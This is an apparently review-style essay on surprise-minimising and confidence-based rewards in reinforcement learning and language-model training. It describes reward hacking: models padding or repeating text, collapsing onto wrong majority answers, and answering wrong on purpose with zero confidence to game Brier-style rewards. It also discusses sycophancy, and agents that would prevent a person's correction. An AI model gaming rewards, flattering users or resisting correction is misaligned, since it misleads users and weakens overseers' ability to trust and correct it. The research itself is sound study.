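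In their rejoinder, *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, Sun and Firestone add a drip and a thermostat to the dark room so that it meets every bodily expectation, and they doubt that anyone would stay. A theorist can answer that people also expect friends and hikes. Sun and Firestone object that what a person wants determines which predictions count as optimistic, so they think this answer reintroduces desires as predictions. To the reply that people minimise prediction error over the long run, they ask how long the run is and how a last adventure would improve a terminally ill patient's later predictions. Klein agrees that a theory must describe how motivation actually works, not just match all observed behaviour.

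The two replies would add different things to an agent's design. One adds an expectation that the agent will act to fulfil and will not revise, which works as a goal that the designer has to choose. The other adds a reward for information gain, which is a second objective with the strengths and weaknesses described in the earlier sections. The only point in the debate that needs neither addition is that an agent that plans ahead will gather information whenever that information helps it avoid surprise later.

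### Where the information-seeking term comes from

Expected free energy, which the agent tries to make as small as possible, is

G = −E[ log₂ p̃(o) ] − I(X; O).

Here p̃(o) is the probability of an observation under a model that the designer has biased towards what the agent should want. Any reward r(o) can be written this way by setting p̃(o) proportional to 2^r(o), so the first term is an ordinary reward in different notation. The second term is the expected information gain about the hidden state. Seth and colleagues wrote that such terms follow from the mathematics and are not added ad hoc.

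Three of the four people who signed that letter came to a different conclusion in a technical paper the same year. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, asked what happens if one takes the free energy used for perception and simply applies it to future observations. The result, which they call the free energy of the future, is

F = −E[ log₂ p̃(o | x) ] + I(X; O).

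Information gain now has a plus sign, so it counts as a cost. They conclude that an agent minimising F would explore as little as possible. Subtracting the expected information gain from F gives exactly G, so the term that makes agents curious is there "by construction".

They then propose a third objective, the *free energy of the expected future*, which is the KL divergence from the future the agent wants to the future it predicts. This has a clear meaning and also contains an information-gain term. The hidden bit and its 80% sensor show how the three compare. Suppose the agent can read either that sensor or a dead one that displays 0 or 1 at random, updates exactly, and has no preference between the two displays. In bits:

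| Quantity to minimise | Working sensor | Dead sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Free energy of the future | 1 | 1 |
| Expected free energy | 0.722 | 1 |
| Free energy of the expected future | 0 | 0 |

Only expected free energy favours the working sensor. The free energy of the future penalises the working sensor's 0.278 bits of information, but that sensor's readings are less noisy by the same amount, so the agent is indifferent. The third objective rewards both information and outcomes that stay random even when the state is known, and in this case the two rewards add up to the same total for both sensors. So even if a formula can be written with an information-gain term, the whole formula may not reward information.

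Later papers have mostly moved the addition elsewhere. *Active Inference and Epistemic Value in Graphical Models* (2021) describes expected free energy as "explicitly constructed to elicit information-seeking behavior". *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2025) derives it from ordinary free energy, up to a term for the complexity of the plan, but only after adding "epistemic priors" chosen for that purpose to the agent's model. The derivation is sound, but the preference for information comes from those priors.

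### Agents that minimise surprise

Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, built agents with no curiosity term and no task reward. The agent's reward for reaching a state *s* is

r = log p(s),

where p is a simple statistical model of the states it has visited so far in the same episode. The program starts a fresh model for each episode. An agent can therefore raise its reward by returning to familiar states, or by accepting some surprise early on to reach a place where later states will all be alike.

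The test environments become disorderly unless the agent intervenes. In *Tetris*, falling pieces pile up in new patterns, and the way to keep the board familiar is to clear rows by completing them. After 3,000 rounds of training, the agent played almost perfectly and stopped losing, matching an agent rewarded for not losing. In the shooting game *Doom*, it learned to dodge fireballs. A simulated humanoid that began each episode sliding towards a cliff learned to brace itself at the edge. By contrast, agents rewarded for novelty built increasingly varied piles of blocks in *Tetris* and jumped off the cliff in the humanoid task.

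Berseth and colleagues also measured when to expect such results. In *Tetris*, the surprise-minimiser lowered the entropy of the visited states by 11.9 units compared with random play, while random network distillation raised it by only 1.5. Random play is already about as disorderly as the game gets, so lowering the entropy takes skill. In the Atari game *Berzerk*, the surprise-minimiser lowered entropy by only 2.9 units, while random network distillation raised it by 17.2. A random agent already sees little variety in that game, so a surprise-minimiser has almost nothing to do.

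The *HauntedHouse* test bears on the dispute between Seth and colleagues and their critics. Enemies chase the agent through a maze, and a safe room lies behind doors that move between episodes. The trained agent searches for the doors, accepting more surprise at the start in return for much less later, as the long-run argument predicts. Its final objective contains no term for information, but to learn this strategy the agent needed a bonus for rarely visited states during training, as well as the surprise objective. Planning ahead can justify exploration once the agent knows that a safe room exists, but it does little to help the agent discover that the room exists.

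In another experiment, Berseth and colleagues used built-in expectations to instruct an agent. Before play began, they filled its statistical model with pictures of a *Tetris* board in a chosen pattern, and the agent then arranged its blocks to resemble the pattern. They did the same with eight recordings of walking to help a humanoid learn to walk.

### Combining surprise-seeking with surprise-avoiding

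*Explore and Control with Adversarial Surprise* (Fickinger, Jaques and colleagues, 2021) has two policies take turns steering one agent. *Control* earns reward for avoiding surprise during its turn. *Explore* earns reward for the surprise that Control encounters afterwards, so it gets no reward from noise that Control can easily escape.

Their analysis assumes that the agent sees noisy observations but that each observation could come from only one true state. The entropy of the observations then splits into two parts:

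H(observations) = average noise within a state + H(states).

An agent that maximises the left-hand side spends time in each state in proportion to 2 to the power of that state's noise in bits. With three quiet rooms and one room containing three bits of noise, it spends 8/11 of its time, or 73%, in the noisy room. If Control can always retreat to a quiet state, the noise term becomes constant, so Explore can only maximise the variety of states. Fickinger and colleagues prove that the pair then comes within T steps of every state, where T is the length of Control's turn. The proof requires that a quiet state lie exactly T steps from every state, which is a strong assumption for a real environment.

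In a grid of four rooms, some dark and some with flashing lights, the pair, Explore and Control, visited every room during training. The lights distracted the agent trained with random network distillation, while the surprise-minimising agent stayed in the dark rooms or turned to face a wall. Control first learned to retreat to a dark room, Explore then learned to go back to the lights, and Control finally learned to lock the door between the dark room and the lights.

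The researchers also trained agents without the game score and then measured the scores they obtained. The surprise-minimiser did best in *Freeway*, where avoiding surprise means not being hit by cars, and poorly in the other Atari games, where it hid from enemies. One of those games was *Assault*, which had looked very promising on Berseth and colleagues' entropy measure. A large fall in entropy shows that an agent has found a way to keep its experience uniform, which it can sometimes do by hiding.

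In *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2024) let a single agent choose at the start of each episode whether to minimise or seek surprise. They first tested each drive separately in two small worlds. In one, where butterflies fly about at random, the surprise-minimiser caught the butterflies because that made the scene stop changing, while the surprise-seeker left them alone. In the other, a maze where nothing moves, the surprise-minimiser stood still and the surprise-seeker found the goal.

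To choose a drive, the program compares the entropy of the agent's experience with that of a random agent and favours the drive that produces the larger relative difference, whether an increase or a decrease. The adaptive agent consistently reached the goal in the maze. But the comparison measures the size of the agent's influence regardless of how the agent uses it. In the small butterfly world, the two drives changed the entropy by about the same amount, because dodging butterflies in a cramped space is as hard as catching them, so the comparison gave little basis for choosing the useful behaviour.

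### Forecasts that make themselves true

A forecaster can lower its surprise without touching anything if people act on what it announces. Suppose a program publishes the probability that a bank will fail this year, and depositors respond. If it announces *q*, the bank then fails with some probability f(q). The forecaster's expected loss under the log score is

L(q) = H(f(q)) + D( f(q) ‖ q ),

which is the same split of average surprise that explained the noisy TV. The difference is that the announcement now affects the entropy too, so the forecaster can lower its loss by making the outcome more certain.

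Suppose depositors react so that half of such banks fail when the program announces a failure probability of 0.5, and 99% fail when it announces 0.99. Both forecasts are exactly right, so the second term is zero in both cases. The expected loss is 1 bit for the first and 0.08 bits for the second, so training on the log score favours the announcement that ruins the bank. A grounded reward does not prevent this, because the log score already compares the forecast with what really happened. Announcing 0.99 makes the outcome more predictable, as the switch did by setting the hidden bit to 0.

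The best-scoring forecast need not be accurate. Suppose depositors mostly follow the forecast, so that announcing a failure probability of q makes the actual probability f(q) = 0.1 + 0.8q. The only accurate announcement is then 0.5, with a loss of 1 bit. Announcing 0.96 leads to failure 86.8% of the time and has a loss of 0.66 bits, which is close to the minimum. By symmetry, 0.04 scores equally well, so the score does not distinguish between saving the bank and destroying it. Squared error is worse, because it favours announcing 1 or 0, with a loss of 0.10 against 0.25 for the accurate forecast.

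Whether a forecaster finds these announcements depends on how it is trained. If engineers repeatedly refit it to the outcomes that followed its last forecast, an initial 0.9 becomes 0.82, then 0.756, and eventually settles at the accurate 0.5. Refitting treats each batch of outcomes as given. Reinforcement learning, which tries different announcements and keeps those that score well, moves towards 0.96 or 0.04. Scoring only forecasts that are withheld from everyone who could act on them can remove the incentive. But these forecasts describe what happens when nobody sees a forecast, which may not be what the depositors want to know.

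As a theory of people, predictive processing has the same difficulty. People who expect to drink too much tonight often bring less cash, or ask a friend to watch them, because they want the prediction to fail. Sun and Firestone point out that if people acted to fulfil their predictions, this expectation should make them drink more.

### Beliefs that the agent never tests

An agent can also stay certain of something false because its actions never produce evidence against it. Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Traps*, analyse this with a concept from economics, *Berk–Nash equilibrium*. The agent can represent only a limited set of models of the world, which may not include the true one. It adopts whichever model best fits the data that its own actions generate:

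best models = those that minimise Σ π(a) D( Q(a) ‖ Q_θ(a) ).

Here π(a) is how often the agent takes action *a*, Q(a) is the true distribution of what follows, and Q_θ(a) is what model θ predicts. The agent then takes the action that looks best under the best-fitting model. An action is in equilibrium if it still looks best under the model that best fits the data it produces.

Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 for naming the hidden bit correctly after one sensor reading. One sensor is right 60% of the time. Another is right 90% of the time, but using it subtracts 0.05 from the reward. The average reward is therefore 0.6 with the first sensor and 0.85 with the second. If the agent's model assumes that all sensors are equally reliable, the agent infers from the weaker sensor's record that the better one is also right 60% of the time and not worth the penalty. Trying the better sensor does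 not correct this, because the agent raises its estimate for both sensors and goes back to the weaker one.

In another version, the model gives each sensor its own reliability, but the agent starts out believing that the better one is right 60% of the time on average. The agent still never pays for that sensor, and nothing it sees contradicts its belief. In this version, a few trials would correct the error, and a large enough reward for information gain would lead the agent to run them. When the sensors share one reliability, the agent expects to learn the same amount from either, so the reward gives it no reason to switch.

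Behaviour in this framework may also never settle, so Xu and colleagues use a broader test. It starts with all actions and repeatedly removes those that no belief learnable from the remaining actions could justify. A Bayesian agent in an unchanging environment ends up taking only the actions that survive, according to an earlier theorem from economics. In the sensor example with a shared reliability, the first round removes the better sensor.

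They apply this to *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with users who are wrong. In their account, the model cannot distinguish approval from accuracy, so each approving response to a flattering answer strengthens its belief that flattery is correct. They report that experiments on six families of language models reproduced the regions of safe and unsafe behaviour that the theory predicts, and they recommend changing what the agent can believe instead of raising the rewards and penalties. The match is evidence that models behave as if they held such a belief, but it does not locate the belief inside the network, and other explanations of sycophancy could produce similar patterns. Language models that grow more certain of their own answers can enter a comparable loop without outside feedback.

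### Control that someone wanted

People often want machines to be predictable. *Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control* (2021) took an agent that manages energy demand through prices and added Berseth and colleagues' reward, with a weight of 0.12, to its usual reward. Energy use became steadier in simulation. Rewarding agents for avoiding surprise helped in these cases because a lost game of *Tetris*, a fall from a cliff and a swing in energy demand are all both harmful and surprising.

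An agent that faces the wall earns the same kind of reward, even though the lights behind it keep flashing. It has made its own observations uniform without changing the world, so an evaluator can detect this by measuring the room with a separate camera. The camera would not expose the bank forecaster, because the forecaster really does control events. It also would not show whether anyone wanted the door locked. To judge that, the evaluator needs a statement of the task, which an entropy reward does not contain.

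Berseth and colleagues suggest that surprise minimisation might limit the damage from a badly specified task reward by discouraging unusual behaviour that the designer probably did not intend. That could work while the agent's ordinary behaviour is acceptable. When it is not, a person stepping in to correct the agent is the unusual event, and an agent rewarded for familiar observations has a reason to prevent it.

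## Language models rewarded for their own confidence

A language model rewarded for certainty can earn that reward by writing text that is easy to predict, which is a version of the dark-room problem. Even so, several research groups have trained models with their own certainty as the only reward, and many of the models improved at mathematics.

Reinforcement learning on mathematics or programming normally requires people to supply a correct answer or a set of tests for every problem. Rewarding a model for its own certainty is attractive because it requires only the problems. But the agent and the estimator are then the same network, so training changes the estimator along with the behaviour it measures.

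### Three measures of certainty

Before writing each token (a word or word fragment), the model gives every token v in its vocabulary a probability pₜ(v). The entropy reward averages the entropy H of these forecasts over the T tokens of a response and reverses the sign:

r = −(1/T) Σₜ H(pₜ).

Self-certainty is the average divergence between pₜ and the uniform distribution U, which gives each of the V tokens in the vocabulary the same probability:

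r = (1/T) Σₜ D(U ‖ pₜ) = −(1/TV) Σₜ Σᵥ log [V pₜ(v)].

The majority-vote reward ignores these probabilities and compares final answers. The program samples N responses to the same problem and pays

r = 1 if a response gives the most common of the N answers, and 0 otherwise.

Entropy and self-certainty can rank the confidence of two forecasts differently. Suppose the vocabulary has four tokens. A forecast of 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% has an entropy of 0.24 bits and a self-certainty of 2.99 bits. A forecast of 50%, 49.8%, 0.1% and 0.1% has an entropy of 1.02 bits and a self-certainty of 3.48 bits. The entropy reward is higher for the first forecast because its entropy is lower, but the self-certainty reward is higher for the second, even though the model is almost evenly split between two tokens. Self-certainty depends mainly on how firmly the model rules out unlikely tokens, and a real vocabulary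 has tens of thousands of those.

Most of the experiments feed these rewards into group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). This method compares each response with the others sampled for the same problem and reinforces it in proportion to its *advantage*:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward in the group) / (standard deviation in the group).

A separate penalty usually discourages the model from moving far from where it started.

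### What the models gained

In *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) introduced Intuitor, which uses self-certainty as the only reward. They trained models on 7,500 competition mathematics problems without the answers, then compared them with models trained with GRPO on the correct answers or on majority votes. The table gives accuracy in per cent for Qwen2.5-3B, a model with three billion parameters. GSM8K and MATH500 test mathematics, LiveCodeBench tests writing code, and CRUXEval-O tests predicting the output of code.

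| Reward | GSM8K | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 67.3 | 54.4 | 9.3 | 23.6 |
| Correct answers | 82.6 | 63.6 | 8.5 | 34.1 |
| Majority vote | 82.0 | 63.6 | 8.6 | 29.9 |
| Self-certainty | 79.2 | 61.2 | 15.3 | 41.6 |

Rewarding self-certainty worked slightly worse than rewarding correct answers on mathematics and clearly better on code, which was not in the training data. On a model with 14 billion parameters, though, it raised the MATH500 score from 67.4% to 77.0%, compared with 75.8% for rewarding correct answers. The largest gain, from 9.0% to 53.0%, was in a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Before training, that model had mostly produced repetitive nonsense when given a chat-style prompt, so much of the gain came from learning to respond properly at all.

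*Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested the entropy reward on six models from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, accuracy rose from 76.2% to 82.3% on MATH500 and from 11.0% to 27.0% on AIME, a much harder set of 30 competition problems. To check whether the model had only learned to put its answers in the required format, the researchers trained another copy with a reward for format alone. That copy reached 77.4% on MATH500 and 15.6% on AIME, as did a copy trained with random rewards, so most but not all of the improvement on AIME depended on measuring confidence.

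For every benchmark except GSM8K, the models trained on the test questions, without the answers. GSM8K had separate training and test sets, and there the format reward did better than the entropy reward for three of the six models. The evidence that the entropy reward helps on unseen questions is therefore weaker than the headline gains suggest.

Both groups also measured the link between confidence and accuracy. Zhao and colleagues found that correct responses on MATH500 had significantly higher self-certainty than incorrect ones. Training with Intuitor made this gap larger than training on correct answers did, although it also raised confidence overall. Prabhudesai and colleagues found that the correlation was strongest in the last few tokens of a response, around the final answer, and weak in the early ones. They also show confidence and accuracy rising together during training, but this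 is weaker evidence because any two quantities that rise over the same period will correlate.

*CoRE* (Mehrish, 2026) also found gains from majority voting, in tests of seven models on five benchmarks. Using it as the reward improved accuracy by an average of 20.4 percentage points over the untrained models. Adding the similarity of the responses' reasoning and the model's confidence to the reward raised the average gain to 21.7 points.

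### Sharpening

A model can improve without receiving any new evidence, even though an exact estimator would gain no information from rereading its own answers. A mathematics problem already determines its answer, and a model can have the knowledge to solve it without doing so every time. For example, a model that gets a problem right in 60% of its attempts would always get it right if it gave its most common answer every time.

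Suppose a model chooses between two answers to each of 100 problems. It gives the right answer 60% of the time on 70 of them and 40% of the time on the other 30, so its average accuracy is 54%. If training sharpens the model until it always gives its more common answer, accuracy rises to 70%. If the model instead starts at 60% on only 30 problems and at 40% on the other 70, the same training lowers accuracy from 46% to 30%. On the training problems, sharpening can move accuracy only as far as the share of problems where the most common answer was already right.

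He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, prove a version of this for majority voting. In their analysis, a full update changes the probability p of the winning answer to

p′ = p e^(1/β) / (p e^(1/β) + 1 − p),

where β is the strength of the penalty for departing from the current model. The odds of the winning answer are multiplied by the same factor each time. Real training steps go only part of the way, but He and colleagues show that the model still ends up giving only its initial majority answer. They assume that the majority answer never changes, which requires enough samples, and that every update raises its probability. They argue that the certainty rewards sharpen the model's initial preferences in a similar way.

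They checked this by training a small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, on 25 problems one at a time, rewarding it for giving its own text a high probability. Training changed whether the model's most probable response was correct in only three cases: two went from wrong to right and one from right to wrong. In the other 22, the model became more certain of the answer it was already most likely to give.

### Raising certainty without reasoning

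A reward for certainty does not depend on what the model is certain about, so a model can earn it by repeating text, which is easy to predict. Zhao and colleagues tested the entropy reward on their 1.5-billion-parameter model, which already repeated itself often. After a few updates, it produced the same character whatever the prompt. Prabhudesai and colleagues' results are consistent with this, because their models had already been trained to follow instructions and so were less prone to this failure at the start. On the 3-billion-parameter model, accuracy reached a similar peak with the entropy reward and with self-certainty. Over two passes through the data, it then declined steadily with the entropy reward but stayed near its peak with self-certainty.

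Small changes to the reward formula determine which kind of empty text gets the highest reward. If the reward is the probability of the whole response, short responses score higher. When every token has a probability of 0.9, a response of ten tokens has a probability of 0.35, but a response of 100 tokens has a probability of about 0.00003. Averaging the log probability over the tokens removes this bias but rewards padding. Ten tokens with probability 0.9 average −0.152 bits, and adding 90 tokens with probability 0.99 raises the average to −0.028. Zhao and colleagues found that responses quickly shrank with the first reward and grew too long with the second. Accuracy suffered in both cases.

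They also compared a fixed scorer, a frozen copy of the original model, with one that changes during training. With the fixed scorer, the model in training learned after about 100 updates to append a second, already solved problem to its answer. Its responses suddenly became much longer and its accuracy collapsed. This likely worked because the frozen copy predicted the text of the solved problem with high confidence, which raised the average. When the current version of the model did the scoring, training remained stable. Zhao and colleagues conclude that updating the scorer prevents this kind of exploitation.

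Li and colleagues' frozen reference model is harder to exploit in this way because it scores the probability of a known correct answer. Appending irrelevant text can raise that probability only through an error in the reference model. A frozen confidence score is not tied to the correct answer, so it gives the model a fixed target to exploit.

Zhao and colleagues' other results suggest that updating the scorer helps but isn't enough. Even before training, their seven-billion-parameter model tended to solve the given problem and then start on an unrelated one. With the original settings, training on self-certainty strengthened this tendency until the model's behaviour collapsed. They fixed this with a simpler prompt, a lower learning rate and more samples per problem. When they optimised self-certainty directly as a loss, instead of using it to compare sampled responses, accuracy rose at first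 and then collapsed.

### Electing the wrong answer

Majority voting avoids rewards for repetitive wording, because only the final answer counts. Its weakness is that the votes all come from the same model. Suppose the model gives one wrong answer 60% of the time and the right answer 40% of the time. The probability that at least five of nine samples give the wrong answer is

Σ C(9, k) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4⁹⁻ᵏ for k = 5 to 9, which is 0.733.

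The vote therefore picks the wrong answer about 73% of the time. When it does, an update that doubles the winner's odds raises the wrong answer's share from 60% to 75%, and the next vote picks it 95% of the time. In the other 27% of cases, the right answer wins the first vote and its share rises from 40% to 57%, so training can move toward the right answer by luck. Luck matters less with more samples. With 65 samples, the first vote already picks the wrong answer about 95% of the time.

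GRPO makes it harder for a minority answer to recover. If a share v of the responses agree with the majority, the advantages are

√((1 − v)/v) for a response in the majority and −√(v/(1 − v)) for a dissenting one.

When eight of nine responses agree, each of the eight has an advantage of 0.35 and the ninth has an advantage of −2.83. *JURY-RL* (2026) proves that as agreement approaches 100%, the reinforcement for majority responses approaches zero, while the penalty for dissenting ones grows without limit. A correct response that has become rare is therefore penalized most strongly when it appears. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is named after this kind of failure.

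In *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) state the result as a proposition on "model collapse". Under a majority-vote reward, the probability of the model's most probable answer converges to 1 as training proceeds, and the model earns the full reward even if that answer is wrong. They add that a model could exploit the vote by answering "0" to every mathematics problem.

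The proposition alone does not explain how a model would come to answer "0" to every problem, because it predicts that the model will settle on the answer it initially favoured for each one, which is rarely "0". But all the problems share one network, so an update that makes an answer more likely on one problem can also make it more likely on others. A model that always gives the same answer produces a unanimous vote on every problem.

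Zhang and colleagues propose rewarding responses whose intermediate steps point to their own final answer rather than to the answers other responses reached. On a broad general-knowledge test, 82% of the intermediate steps in correct responses pointed to the response's own answer, compared with 24% in incorrect ones. In their training curves, this reward continued to match the truth while majority voting became less reliable. But final accuracy hardly differed. A 3-billion-parameter model scored 68.2% on MATH500 with their reward and 67.8% with majority voting.

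The danger is greatest on difficult problems. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that the share of questions with a wrong majority answer rises sharply with difficulty. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on the 2025 AIME problems, where almost every majority answer was wrong. Agreement among its samples rose towards 100% while its accuracy fell to zero, so the run would have looked successful to anyone monitoring only the reward.

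### When the gains turn into losses

He et al. tested how long such training keeps working by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems. At first, rewarding the majority answer worked as well as or better than rewarding the correct one. Later, the reward kept rising while accuracy on three benchmarks fell.

They then tuned five rewards separately, varying the sampling temperature, the batch size, the number of samples and the penalty for drifting from the original model. Performance eventually declined under nearly every setting, most slowly with self-certainty and majority voting. Rewarding the probability of the whole response produced very short answers, and the two entropy rewards produced repetition. When He and colleagues combined the most stable settings, the model still collapsed after about 1,000 steps. Zhao and colleagues' main runs lasted 58 to 117 steps, so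 they do not show that self-certainty would remain stable in longer training.

The starting model strongly affects when the decline begins. With majority voting, Qwen2.5-1.5B's rewards had almost stopped matching the truth by step 200, whereas a version already trained on worked solutions stayed above 80% agreement throughout. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B failed by step 40. He and colleagues propose using the step at which agreement drops below 1% to predict how much a model would gain from training on correct answers. Across seven models, a later collapse went with a larger gain. The test requires correct answers, although they describe it as needing none, because the agreement they track compares each reward with the one that the correct answer would have given.

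Whether performance collapses also depends on the number of training problems. He and colleagues trained on subsets of different sizes for 600 steps each. Performance remained stable with 32 or 128 problems but collapsed with 512 or more. They repeated the runs with 32 and 512 problems from three random starts and got the same outcome each time. Their explanation is that a model can become certain about a few problems through local changes, while thousands of problems force changes that affect everything it does. Consistent with this, the KL divergence from the original model was about twice as large after training on 512 problems as after training on 32.

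Training on a small set can preserve a model's general ability even when the majority answers it is rewarded for are wrong. He and colleagues trained a model on only 32 problems, all chosen because its majority answer was wrong. After 100 steps, every majority answer was still wrong, yet accuracy on two other benchmarks had improved. In the run on the 30 AIME problems, by contrast, accuracy fell to zero. The results probably differ because that run measured accuracy on the training problems themselves. A model that becomes certain of a wrong answer to a training problem stops giving the right one, but the same training can strengthen answers to other problems that it was already inclined to get right.

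A developer can therefore expect a gain when the model's most common answers are mostly right, when it already writes coherent responses, and when training is short or uses few problems. Without an answer key, only the length of training and the number of problems are easy to check. The method works least well on questions at the edge of the model's ability, where the model most needs to improve, because its confidence is least reliable there. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) warn more generally in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that rewards become more vulnerable to correlated errors and exploitation as they depend less on independent evidence.

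He and colleagues therefore favour rewards from an outside check, such as running a program or verifying a proof. In one experiment, they had models build arithmetic expressions that equal a target number and then judge their own solutions, since checking an expression is easier than finding one. Around step 200, the model began to exploit its own judgements, and their agreement with the truth fell. Agreement then recovered and stayed above 50%, while real performance continued to improve. The entropy reward did much worse on the same task.

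### Confidence rewards that use an answer key

With an answer key, the program can compare confidence with the truth. This produces a grounded reward, but a model can still game it if it controls both the answer and the stated confidence. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, studied models that give an answer along with a confidence c between 0 and 1. The program pays f(c) if the answer is right and g(c) if it is wrong. If the answer is right with probability p, the expected reward is

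E(c, p) = p f(c) + (1 − p) g(c).

They define a reward as *non-hackable* if it meets three conditions:

- Higher confidence raises the payment for a right answer and lowers it for a wrong one.
- For any p, the expected reward is highest when the model states c = p.
- The expected reward for honest confidence, E(p, p), rises with p, so it always pays to give the answer most likely to be right.

The third condition is the easiest to overlook. The Brier score, a standard measure of forecasts with f(c) = −(1 − c)² and g(c) = −c², meets the first two conditions but fails the third. E(p, p) = −p(1 − p), which is −0.25 for an answer with an even chance of being right and 0 for an answer that is certainly wrong. A model can therefore earn the maximum by deliberately giving a wrong answer and stating zero confidence. It makes its belief accurate by changing the fact it describes, as the agent did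 with the switch that set the hidden bit to 0.

Adding one point for a right answer gives E(p, p) = p² and removes the incentive, but the point must be large enough relative to the Brier term. If the Brier term counts double, E(p, p) = p(2p − 1), which is negative below p = 0.5. On a question the model could get right 40% of the time, an honest attempt earns −0.08 on average, which is less than the 0 it would earn for a deliberate error.

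Tan and colleagues prove a general test. A reward satisfies a weak version of the three conditions, which allows ties, exactly when

f′(c)/(c − 1) = g′(c)/c ≤ 0

at every confidence level, and when a right answer pays at least as much as a wrong one at the lowest confidence. The equality makes honest confidence optimal. The sign ensures that the gap between f and g never shrinks as confidence rises, so checking it at the lowest confidence is enough.

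They tested these rewards on three small models and four sets of questions. The table shows one of the clearest results, from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The model answered questions about supplied documents after the researchers had removed two of the documents at random. Harder questions were missing more of the documents needed to answer them. Accuracy is in per cent, and H(p) is the entropy of a coin with bias p, in nats.

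| Reward | E(p, p) | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | p | 62.7 | 42.5 | 21.0 |
| Correctness plus Brier score | p² | 63.2 | 41.8 | 20.3 |
| Correctness plus double Brier score | p(2p − 1) | 53.0 | 23.2 | 9.6 |
| Correctness plus log score | p − H(p) | 20.2 | 6.2 | 2.0 |
| Brier score only | −p(1 − p) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

With the double Brier term, the model lost 16% of its accuracy on easy questions and 54% on hard ones. This fits the theory, because a deliberate error raises the expected reward only when the chance of being right is below one half. For the log score, the threshold is about 0.65, and the model lost more accuracy. By the end of training, it sometimes answered "Unknown" with zero confidence. This may be reasonable when the necessary document is missing, but the lost accuracy on easy questions shows that the model also stopped answering questions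 it could have got right.

Models did not always game the reward when they had an incentive to. The double Brier term reduced accuracy on hard questions only from 32.3% to 31.9% on one set of mathematics problems, but reduced it to almost zero at every level of difficulty on another. Tan and colleagues leave explaining this difference to future work.

A non-hackable reward did not guarantee good results either. A hybrid of the Brier and log scores, which strictly meets all three conditions, lowered accuracy on the easy questions of that second set to 33.1%, compared with 53.1% when the reward depended only on correctness. The conditions ensure that the best policy is honest and makes a full effort, but training may not find that policy.

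## Agents paid by a learned model of a belief

A language model that is rewarded for its own confidence scores itself. A designer can instead use a second model to do the scoring. The second model reads the agent's observations and outputs a belief about some fact outside both of them. Researchers have tried this with simulated robots that look for a gas leak and with tutors that have to find out how a student likes to learn. Models that search for documents often still score themselves, but the scoring uses the true answer.

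### A robot that looks for a source

Shi and colleagues simulate a robot that must locate the source of a gas, heat or similar field. At each step the robot moves a fixed distance and takes one noisy reading. It has to infer the source's location and strength, how the wind blows, and how fast the field spreads and decays. In a real search nobody may be able to tell the robot it has found the source, so it stops when it is certain enough of the location.

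A particle filter approximates the exact belief with a list of complete guesses, called particles, each with a weight. After a reading, the filter multiplies every weight by the probability of that reading if the guess were right, then rescales the weights to sum to one. Suppose four guesses start with weights of 0.25, and the reading has probability 0.8 under the first, 0.4 under the second and 0.2 under the other two. The new weights are 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125. The robot's reward is the KL divergence from the old weights to the new:

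r = Σ w′ log₂(w′/w) = 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 0 + 0.25 × (−1) = 0.25 bits.

When a few particles hold nearly all the weight, the filter copies those, drops the rest, and shifts the copies slightly to keep the guesses distinct.

Shi and colleagues call this filter the teacher. It would make each step 6.5 times slower, which is too slow for a robot in the field, so they also train a small student network to produce a similar belief directly from the readings, as one bell curve for each unknown quantity. The robot chooses its moves from the student's belief and stops when the student's spread for the location falls below a threshold. They discard the filter after training, so the finished robot relies on a learned belief, although its reward was never computed from one.

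They say that this prevents reward hacking by construction. The reward is not grounded, and it rewards movement of the belief, so an agent could exploit a flawed estimator by pushing its belief back and forth. But this robot cannot fake readings, and the simulator produces them with the probabilities that the filter assumes, so the guarantees for exact updating nearly apply. The robot also gains nothing by tricking the student into an early stop, because the reward for a step is never negative. Outside the simulator, the protection would depend on how accurately the filter models the wind and the sensor.

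Shi and colleagues also found that the robot learned much faster from the KL reward than from a reward for successful completion alone. It reached a 70% success rate after 0.32 million training steps instead of 1.10 million, and its final success rate was 95% instead of 79%.

### When the student sets the reward

The student's errors could be worth money to the robot. If the student's estimate moves by a distance *d* while its spread stays at σ, the KL divergence between the two bell curves is

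D = d² / (2σ²) nats.

Halving σ quadruples the reward for the same change in the student's estimate. If σ is too small in some part of the map, the robot can earn more there without learning more. In the simplest version, the student's only inputs are the current reading and position, so a robot could in principle keep earning reward by walking back and forth between two spots where the student's estimates differ. Shi and colleagues mention that the input may also include a summary of past readings, which would make this harder.

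One experiment tested the danger by computing the reward from the student's belief and leaving the rest of the system unchanged. The table compares this change with the others. The last column is the negative log-likelihood of the true values, which is lower when the final belief gives them more probability.

| Version | Success | Steps | Location error | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
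| Full system | 0.95 | 18.7 | 0.31 | 1.12 |
| Student's belief sets the reward | 0.89 | 21.8 | 0.43 | 1.58 |
| Another reward replaces the KL reward | 0.87 | 23.1 | 0.44 | 1.47 |
| No particle filter in training | 0.82 | 24.8 | 0.52 | 1.74 |
| Particle filter kept after training | 0.88 | 21.2 | 0.38 | 1.28 |
| No shifting of copied particles | 0.88 | 22.5 | 0.40 | 1.39 |
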